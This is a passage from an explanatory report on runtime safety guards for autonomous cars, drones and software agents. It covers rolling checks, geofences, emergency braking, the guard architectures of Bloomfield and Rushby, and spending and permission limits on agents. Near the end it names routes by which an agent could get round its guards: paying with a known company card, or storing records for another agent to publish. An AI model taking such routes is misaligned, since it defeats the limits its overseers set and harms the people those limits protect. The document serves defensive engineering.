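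The simplest check compares each reading only with the one before it, so it can miss a slow drift. In one example, an aircraft tracks another whose speed should stay at 0.5, using a sensor with an error of up to 0.1. Two successive readings can therefore differ by up to 0.2 without contradicting the model. The other aircraft's speed drifts for two steps without an alarm, and the check raises one only at the third step, when the reading jumps by more than 0.2.

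A rolling check solves this by carrying forward the range of true values that still fit all the readings so far. The difference shows when the model assumes a car brakes at 4 m/s² or more, but the car manages only 3 m/s². The guard reads the car's speed every 0.1 seconds from a sensor that can be wrong by 0.1 m/s. The last column gives the speeds that fit both the model and all the readings so far.

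| Time since braking began | Reading | Speeds that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20.0 m/s | 19.9 to 20.1 |
| 0.1 s | 19.7 m/s | 19.6 to 19.7 |
| 0.2 s | 19.4 m/s | 19.3 only |
| 0.3 s | 19.1 m/s | None |

The rolling check fails after 0.3 seconds. A check on successive pairs of readings would pass every time, because a measured fall of 0.3 m/s could be a real fall of 0.4 m/s with some sensor error.

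Mitsch and Platzer generated checks for five systems, including a train controller and a ground robot, and simulated three of them with random disturbances. The checks classified every step correctly with perfect sensors but misclassified some with inexact ones. The method still relies on the sensor error staying within its limit. Mitsch and Platzer use sensor fusion for this, combining several sensors to detect faults and correct outliers, so the builder of a self-driving car still has to assure perception.

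### Learning a less cautious model in flight

Comparing predictions with outcomes can also show that a model is too cautious. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), Fisac and colleagues let a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, learn to control its vertical flight while a separate safety controller protected it. In one experiment, the quadrotor started with a conservative model, repeatedly estimated from its flight data how strongly it was being disturbed, and gradually enlarged the set of states it treated as safe. The framework was designed to do this without relying too heavily on poor predictions.

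An example shows why that precaution matters. Suppose a drone descends at 2 m/s and can slow down at 4 m/s² in still air. If the model allows for disturbances of up to 2 m/s², the drone needs 1 metre to stop. If it lowers that bound to 1 m/s² because its flights have been calm, it needs only 67 centimetres, so it can start braking later. If a downdraught of 2 m/s² then arrives when the drone is 70 centimetres above the floor, it will hit the floor at about 1.1 m/s even with full thrust.

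A guard with a learned bound should therefore keep testing it. At each reading, it can calculate the disturbance by subtracting the predicted acceleration from the measured one. If the disturbance exceeds the bound, the guard should go back to the more cautious bound and the smaller safe set. A drone already outside the smaller set should start its fallback at once.

A probabilistic bound needs a different test because occasional failures are expected. A bound meant to hold for 95 per cent of readings should fail about once in 20. If the readings were independent, five failures in 20 readings would happen by luck only about one time in 400. But a single gust affects several readings in a row, so the builder should count gusts instead of readings, which takes longer. A guard that acts only after several failures needs enough margin to keep the system safe through them.

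Platzer describes another way for a guard to become less cautious. The guard keeps several plausible models, permits only actions that pass every model's checks, and discards a model when its predictions fail. A car might start with two models, one in which it brakes at 3 m/s² and one in which it brakes at 4 m/s². In the RSS example, it would have to leave a gap of 58.8 metres until a brake test ruled out the first model, and could then follow at 40.4 metres. The system can plan such tests to find out which model is right. The guarantee requires at least one of the models to be correct, but the correct one may change after the guard has discarded it. This would happen if the road froze after the brake test and the car could then brake at only 3 m/s².

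### When the mismatch appears too late

The braking check that failed after 0.3 seconds would not have prevented a collision. Suppose the car is following at 40.4 metres when the car ahead makes an emergency stop. The guard detects only during its own emergency stop that the brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of 4. With these brakes, the car needed a gap of 58.8 metres. It cannot recover the missing 18.4 metres because it is already braking as hard as it can. Unless there is room to steer aside, the car will collide just as it would have without the check.

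The same information a minute earlier would have been enough, because the guarded car could have opened up the missing distance in less than 20 seconds by driving 1 m/s slower than the car ahead. A runtime check protects the system only if it detects an error while the fallback still works. For each assumption, a builder should therefore calculate how long a dangerous error can go unnoticed and how long the system can tolerate it. If the first time is longer, the runtime check is not enough, and the assumption needs a margin or better evidence in advance.

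An outcome check can come too late to prevent harm. The Cruise robotaxi stopped dragging the pedestrian because its software detected that a wheel was not turning as expected. Stopping probably prevented worse injuries, but the car had already dragged her 6 metres. A software agent has the same problem with actions it cannot undo. If it sends a confidential file to the wrong person, comparing the result with the prediction will reveal the mistake only after the recipient has the file.

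The builder also has to check whether the fallback depends on the same assumption that a failed outcome check has just shown to be false. For example, if the check shows that the brakes are weaker than the model assumed, emergency braking is a poor fallback when the guard still uses the old value to calculate the stopping distance.

### What agreement cannot show

A passed check is evidence about the actions the system has taken, in the conditions at the time. A car that has braked all day at no more than 2 m/s² may have matched its model at thousands of readings. Those readings don't show whether it can brake at 4 m/s², because a car that could brake at only 3 m/s² on a slippery road would have produced the same ones. This is one reason for the occasional brake tests that Koopman and colleagues suggest.

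The problem is greatest for the fallback. The guard relies on it most heavily, but the system may use it only a few times a year, so there is the least operational evidence for it. Regular tests in safe conditions can help, but a test on a dry road provides little evidence of how the fallback would perform on an icy one.

The check also relies on sensor readings. Suppose the gauge in the water tank always reads 3 litres too low. The controller adds 1 litre a second, and the reading rises by 1 litre a second, as the model predicts. When the gauge reads 97 litres, the tank is full, and every check has passed. Keeping a longer history does not help, because the error never changes. Only a second source, such as a float switch near the top of the tank, can reveal it.

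The same problem is more serious when the car's sensors never detect a person, because the predictions match the readings until the collision.

### Slower checks across a fleet

Some errors in a model are too rare or too small for one vehicle to detect. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for these with safety performance indicators, which measure whether the lesser claims in a safety argument hold in service. For a self-driving car, the critical claim might be that it does not collide with pedestrians, and a lesser claim supporting it might be that the car keeps at least 1 metre away from them. Passing a pedestrian at 80 centimetres harms nobody, but if it happens more often than the safety argument allows, something is not working as intended.

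The lesser claim is useful because violations are much more common than collisions. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day. If the design allows for one collision with a pedestrian per million hours, the fleet should have one about every 100 days, and it would take years to notice that the true rate was twice as high. The fleet should record about 10 violations of the buffer a day if the design allows for one per 1,000 hours, and a rise to 30 would stand out on the first day.

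Where the violations occur helps to locate the cause. If one car in this fleet had three violations in a week, when 0.07 were expected, Bloomfield and Rushby would suspect faulty or dirty sensors in that car, which would cause errors in its local model. If violations rise across the whole fleet, the design or the safety argument is more likely at fault. For example, the domain model may underestimate how suddenly pedestrians step off the kerb in a city new to the fleet.

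Engineers can apply the same idea to the guard's model. They could record the braking achieved in every emergency stop, the number of failed outcome checks and the number of times each fallback ran. If each of the fleet's 1,000 cars makes one emergency stop every 100 days, the engineers get 10 braking measurements a day. They should sort these measurements by road surface and weather, or a few stops on ice that fell short of the assumed 4 m/s² will go unnoticed among thousands on dry roads.

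UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, has extensive requirements for such indicators. Bloomfield and Rushby also mention assurance cases that adjust the stated confidence in a system as measurements arrive. An operator could then lower the fleet's top speed or withdraw the fleet from one district while engineers investigate.

If the cars use their own perception to count violations of the buffer, however, they will miss any that involve pedestrians they failed to detect. A fleet with worse perception could then report fewer violations and appear safer. To find the missed violations, the operator needs a separate source, such as roadside cameras, reports from the public or human review of a random sample of the recordings.

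## Basing the guard on a different, assured model

If nobody can assure the model a guard needs, the builder can choose a safety rule that requires much less prediction. Engineers may then be able to assure the guard's model by conventional means, but the guard covers fewer harms or prevents them more crudely.

### A drone inside a fence

Bloomfield and Rushby's main example of an assured guard is a geofence, which keeps a drone inside a fixed portion of airspace. NASA built one for small and medium-sized drones. Dill, Young and Hayhurst write in *SAFEGUARD* that it enforces rules the operator sets before the flight, such as limits on speed and altitude and regions the drone must stay in or out of. It works independently of the autopilot, and Dill and colleagues designed it around a small set of functions that engineers can verify. According to the drone news site Dronebelow, it also carries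 satellite positioning separate from the drone's.

In *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS* (unmanned aircraft systems), Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues divide a geofence's work into four steps: loading the limits, tracking the drone's position, identifying an impending violation and acting to prevent it. The geofence's local model is little more than the drone's position and velocity, and its domain model is a calculation of how far the drone will travel before it stops.

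Suppose the drone flies towards the boundary at 15 m/s. The override takes half a second to respond and then slows the drone at 3 m/s², so the drone needs 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 metres to stop. If its measured position can be wrong by 5 metres, the override must take over at least 50 metres from the boundary. A tailwind that reduces the braking to 2 m/s² would raise this to 69 metres, so the designer has to justify a limit on the wind. If the override cuts the motors instead, a drone at a height of 100 metres would take 4.5 seconds to fall and would travel about 68 metres horizontally in that time, ignoring air resistance.

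Engineers can support each of these numbers with ordinary tests and physics. Young, Dill and colleagues (2017) evaluated NASA's system with many randomly varied simulations and flights on several aircraft. None of this evidence depends on how the drone's controller chooses its actions.

The guarantee covers only harm that requires the drone to break one of the stored limits, such as hitting a person outside the area or an airliner above the altitude limit. Inside the fence, the drone can still hit a farm worker or another drone, drop its parcel on someone or fly into a crane missing from the stored map. The geofence would allow all of these flights, so the operator has to deal with those harms separately, for example by closing the field to people.

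A separate receiver protects the geofence from a fault in the drone's own receiver, but both receivers rely on satellite signals. A false signal that shifts both positions by 200 metres would defeat the autopilot and the geofence. An assurance argument for the geofence has to address that possibility, perhaps with a second source of position data such as an inertial sensor.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that designers can sometimes change the task to make an assured guard possible. For example, an autonomous shuttle bus needs sophisticated perception if it shares the road with cars and pedestrians, but not if it runs on its own isolated track. Many robots can work inside a "virtual cage" like the drone's fence.

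### Automatic emergency braking

A self-driving car can't stay away from other road users, so its guard has to detect them. Automatic emergency braking does this without deciding what they are. A radar measures the distance to an object and how quickly the gap is closing. For a stationary object, the deceleration needed to stop in time is the square of the speed divided by twice the distance. At 20 m/s and 40 metres, that is 5 m/s². A car that can brake at 8 m/s² can wait to brake until the object is 25 metres away, plus the distance the car covers before the brakes take hold.

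This guard would stop for the block of concrete that the car's main perception system misclassified as a cardboard box, but it would also stop for a real cardboard box because it cannot distinguish the two.

AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Performance in the Context of Common Crash Scenarios* (2022) shows how far ordinary products were from the ideal. AAA, the American motoring organisation, tested four popular 2022 models on a closed course:

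| Situation | Crashes avoided | Average cut in impact speed when the car crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car ahead, 30 mph | 17 of 20 | 86% |
| Stationary car ahead, 40 mph | 6 of 20 | 62% |
| Car crossing from the side at an intersection | None | None |
| Left turn in front of an oncoming car | None | None |

Stopping from 40 mph takes 78 per cent more distance than stopping from 30 mph, so the system has to detect the obstacle much further away. In the 40 mph runs that still ended in a crash, braking cut the speed by 62 per cent, to about 15 mph at impact.

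The systems did nothing useful at intersections. A likely reason is that their model covers objects ahead in the car's own path. One second before a collision, a car crossing at 30 mph is still about 13 metres to the side. To brake in time, the guard would have to predict that the other driver will not stop, which requires a much richer domain model.

A perfect guard against rear-end collisions would prevent many of the injuries from crashes but few of the deaths. In the crashes between two passenger vehicles that AAA analysed, rear-end collisions caused 35.6 per cent of the injuries but only 8.4 per cent of the deaths, while side impacts and left turns across oncoming traffic together caused 39 per cent of the deaths. Bloomfield and Rushby add that crashes by human drivers may be a poor guide to how a self-driving car will fail. Self-driving cars can also cause harm without a collision.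 San Francisco reported dozens of cases in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews.

False alarms are the other weakness. Land Line, a trucking magazine, reported in November 2026 that drivers had described overpass shadows and guardrails on bends setting off emergency braking. NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints of braking when there was no obstacle. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane.

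The self-driving software also has to allow for its guard. The guard may brake even when the car could safely pass close to a parked van, so the software must choose a slower or wider path than it would otherwise need.

A car has only a few emergency responses, such as braking or steering away, whatever led to the danger. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the view that this makes the long list of ways to crash matter less, and they accept that a set of simple guards might be enough if engineers could show that it always chooses an appropriate response. Meeting that condition brings back much of the original problem. For example, swerving around a child is the right response only if the next lane is empty, and the guard needs a model of that lane to check that.

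### The US braking rule

The US rule FMVSS 127, issued in May 2024, sets minimum performance for emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) summarise its main requirements in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in its lane at speeds up to 62 mph, and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian.

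NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets a compliance deadline of 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed delaying both dates by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, opens a 60-day comment period, although its title suggests the change is final. The 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts the proposal.

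NHTSA wants the delay because the technology has progressed less than expected. In preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. The agency has also asked for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that a safety group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called the delay unnecessary.

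A product that meets this rule isn't necessarily an assured guard, because passing track tests is far weaker evidence than a justified bound of one failure in a million. Some emergency braking systems also use learned perception, which the requirement to detect pedestrians in the dark probably encourages. Such a system may save more lives than a plain radar, but its local model has the same assurance problem as the main system's model.

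### Eight ways to arrange a guard

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight architectures for a system that uses AI to perceive its surroundings and choose its actions. They describe two kinds of guard. An action guard checks the main system's proposed actions against a detailed local model built by learned perception. A backup guard, such as a geofence or emergency braking, has its own simple model and contains no AI.

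| No. | Arrangement | Model the guard reads | Is the whole assurable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI with no guard | None | No |
| 2 | AI with a backup guard | The backup's own simple model | Yes |
| 3 | AI with an action guard | The same local model as the AI | No |
| 4 | AI with an action guard and a backup | Action guard: the AI's local model. Backup: its own | Yes, because of the backup |
| 5 | Like 3, but the action guard has a separate learned perception system | A second, unassured local model | No |
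| 6 | Like 3, but two different perception systems build one local model together | The combined local model | Weakly |
| 7 | Like 6, with a backup | Action guard: the combined model. Backup: its own | Yes, because of the backup |
| 8 | Like 7, with several backups and a detector that selects among them | Action guard: the combined model. Each backup: its own | Yes, if the detector is assured too |

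"Assurable" here means that engineers can guarantee certain properties, perhaps only a few. Number 2 suits a drone that only has to stay inside a fence. For a self-driving car, Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the backup's coverage and the acceptability of its interventions need careful justification.

In number 3, the guard's logic may be formally verified, but that does not help a pedestrian whom the shared perception system has missed. Number 4 adds a backup, which makes the whole system assurable but does not improve the action guard.

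The difference between numbers 5 and 6 is less clear than their labels suggest. In number 5, if the main perception system misses a pedestrian, the guard's separate system may still detect her. But if the main system makes a bad decision for some other reason, the guard can rely only on its own perception system. In number 6, the guard checks every action against a model that combines both systems. That model needs a sound way to resolve disagreements between them. In the Uber crash, the flickering classifications came partly from a poor method of combining sensors.

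The guard's perception in number 5 can be simpler than the main system's. To predict what pedestrians and drivers will do, the main system has to know whether an object is a pedestrian or a car, and where a driver is looking. The guard could treat every object alike and surround it with a generous safety zone. Bloomfield and Rushby find it intuitive that such a model would be more trustworthy, but they say this is hard to prove. Disagreements between the two models can also cause false alarms.

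Number 8 uses the small operating domains that Koopman and colleagues call micro-ODDs. In dense traffic, the backup might combine a forward radar with emergency braking. On a motorway, it might use cameras and conventional image processing to look further ahead and slow the car early. Each backup can respond less harshly because its designers know the conditions it will meet.

Running all the backups at once would avoid having to choose one, but their false alarms would add up. Five backups that each raise one false alarm per 1,000 hours would together raise about five in that time. Using a detector to select one backup avoids this, but the detector can select the wrong one. If it does so once in 1,000 emergencies, and the wrong backup does not respond, the protection fails at least once in 1,000 emergencies, however good each backup is. Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector's task may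 be simple enough to do without AI. Whether or not the detector is learned, its builder needs evidence for it as strong as the evidence for the backups.

### An unassured layer in the middle

Numbers 4, 7 and 8 resemble the protection of a nuclear power plant, which usually has three layers. The control system runs the plant efficiently and safely in normal operation. If conditions start to leave a safe range, a limitation system corrects them while the plant keeps running. If they cross a final limit, a shutdown system begins a safe shutdown. All three are carefully engineered, but the safety guarantee depends only on the shutdown system.

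The limitation system is worth having because an emergency shutdown is disruptive and expensive. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a similar middle layer for self-driving cars. Suppose the main system takes an object on the road for a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. Without a middle layer, the emergency system brakes hard at the last moment. A middle layer with its own learned perception might have detected an obstruction much earlier, without identifying it, and changed lanes just in case.

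Nobody can assure this middle layer, but its builder only has to show that it makes emergency stops rare enough to tolerate. Operators can check this by counting the stops. If a plant's control system lets conditions drift ten times a year and the limitation system corrects nine of those, the shutdown system has to act about once a year. If the limitation system stopped working, shutdowns would become almost monthly, and the operators would soon notice.

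The last layer, the shutdown system, should be good enough to handle every demand by itself, unless the builder has evidence that its failures are not concentrated among the demands that get past the limitation system. If the shutdown system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, ten demands a year would lead to an accident at most once in 1,000 years. If the limitation system cuts the ten demands to one, the same failure rate would give at most one accident in 10,000 years. But the demands that get past the limitation system are not a random sample. They may be the difficult ones, and may include all those on which the shutdown system fails. It would then fail up to once in every 1,000 demands that reach it, and the accident rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 years.

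The layers also have to work together. If the emergency brake reacts before the middle layer can change lanes, that layer is useless, but if the brake waits too long, it may fail to stop the car in time. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend designing all the layers as a whole, while keeping the differences between them that the safety argument relies on.

### Why two different systems fail together

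Combining two unassured systems seems like an easier way to get a strong guarantee. Suppose each system fails once in 10,000 demands, and harm occurs only if both fail on the same demand. If their failures are independent, harm occurs once in 100 million demands.

The calculation is correct only if the second system is as reliable when the first has failed as it is at other times. If 5 per cent of the first system's failures also defeat the second, both fail in 0.0001 × 0.05 of all demands, or 5 in a million. That is 500 times the rate for independent failures. The second system is still useful, because one system alone would fail 20 times as often, but it justifies a much weaker claim of reliability.

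Two systems can fail together even if they share no code, sensors or training data, because some situations are hard for any system. For example, one demand in 1,000 might be hard, such as detecting a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road in heavy rain. If each system fails in a tenth of the hard cases and never in the easy ones, each fails once in 10,000 demands overall. If their failures within the hard cases are independent, both fail in a hundredth of those cases, or one demand in 100,000. That is 1,000 times the rate of one in 100 million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

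The Cruise crash is a real example of a hard case. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under a car's wheels. Two perception teams working separately could easily both have left it out. Engineers also don't run out of such cases as they collect more, because rare situations seem to make up a large share of what can go wrong.

Builders can make joint failures less likely by choosing systems with different weaknesses. A camera works poorly in the dark, while a radar does not need light but may have trouble picking out a stationary object among metal structures. The two will fail together only if the conditions that cause each to fail occur at the same time. Training two neural networks on different sets of daytime photographs offers much less protection at night.

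Showing how much a particular pair benefits is harder. Testers can be 95 per cent confident that the second system misses no more than 5 per cent of the first one's failures if it catches all 59 in a sample of 59. If the first system fails once in 10,000 demands, collecting that sample takes about 590,000 demands. To support the figure of one in 100 million, testers would need to show that the second system misses only one in 10,000 of these failures. That takes about 30,000 failures, or 300 million demands, as many as testing the pair directly.

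This is why Bloomfield and Rushby regard independence as another claim too strong for testing to establish. They accept that tests can support modest confidence in independence or show that it is missing, and that combined perception systems are generally more reliable than their parts. That is enough for a middle layer meant to make emergency stops less frequent.

### Checks on software actions that need no forecast

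The builder of a software agent can use the same strategy as the designer of a geofence, even though the agent has no braking distance. The guard checks the proposed action against a fixed rule, without predicting the action's wider consequences.

Take an agent that may spend £500 a day. The guard keeps a record of its payments. If the agent has spent £470 and proposes a purchase of £40, the total would be £510, so the guard blocks it. Strictly speaking, this guard still has a model. Its local model is the amount spent so far, its domain model is addition, and its safe set is every total up to £500. The earlier proof applies, and an engineer can check each premise:

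- Every payment has to pass through the guard. An agent that also knows the number of a company credit card can spend without it.
- The amount must be final. A delivery charge or a change in the exchange rate could take the total over the limit later.
- The record has to be up to date. If the agent has spent £450 and submits two purchases of £40 at the same moment, the guard might compare each with £450 and approve both. To prevent this, it should reserve the money for one purchase before it checks the next.

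Permissions and type checks work similarly. A permission determines which operations the agent can carry out and on what. A type check determines what kind of value an action may contain, such as a number or an address from a given list. The table gives an example of each.

| Rule | What it excludes | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Permission: the agent can read the archive but not change it | The agent deletes or alters archived files | The agent copies a wrong figure from the archive into a contract |
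| Type: a recipient must be an address in the company directory | The agent emails an outsider directly | The agent sends salary details to the wrong colleague |
| Spending limit: £500 a day | The agent pays out more than £500 in a day | The agent spends £500 on useless goods, or signs a contract that costs £10,000 next year |

The harms in the middle column are visible in the action or in the guard's own records. Those in the last column depend on what the action means or leads to. To exclude them by checking each action, the guard would need a richer model that covers who should see the salary details or what the contract commits the company to. Running the action in a sandbox shows its immediate result without a forecast, but not its later consequences.

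A series of actions can also cause harm even if each one is permitted. For instance, an agent might be allowed to read customer records and to publish on the company's website. A rule about past actions can prevent the agent from publishing the records itself by withdrawing its right to publish once it has opened one. This needs no forecast either, but it also stops the agent from publishing unrelated notices. The rule fails if the agent can store the records in a file that another agent later publishes.

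Strict rules are easier to write for a system with a narrow purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a medical advice system built on a general language model. The system doesn't need to ask the model how to make chemical weapons, so its designer can make such requests impossible. The builder of a general-purpose assistant doesn't know in advance which operations the assistant will need, and each additional permission gives it more ways to do something wrong.

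Conventional software can sometimes check a whole result, even when only AI could have produced it. Finding a good delivery schedule for 200 drivers is hard, but a short program can confirm that no driver has to be in two places at once. A theorem prover can check whether a generated program meets its specification and return a counterexample if it does not. Both checks cover only what someone has specified, so a valid schedule may still send a driver down a flooded road.

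Nobody can write such a specification for much of what people want from general agents, such as research and correspondence. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that correctness in this kind of work is hard to define and check, and that people often recognise it only when they see it. External checks on these tasks therefore usually need AI as well.

The learned guards for software agents described earlier can serve as the middle layer in such a system, with permissions and limits as the last. If a learned guard misses a fraudulent invoice, the spending limit still caps that day's payments at £500. But an agent that can send any email has no comparable cap, because one message to the wrong person may do unlimited damage. Its builder could let it write drafts and have a person send them. This makes the agent somewhat less useful, as keeping the shuttle bus off the open road did, and the protection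 depends on how carefully that person checks each draft.
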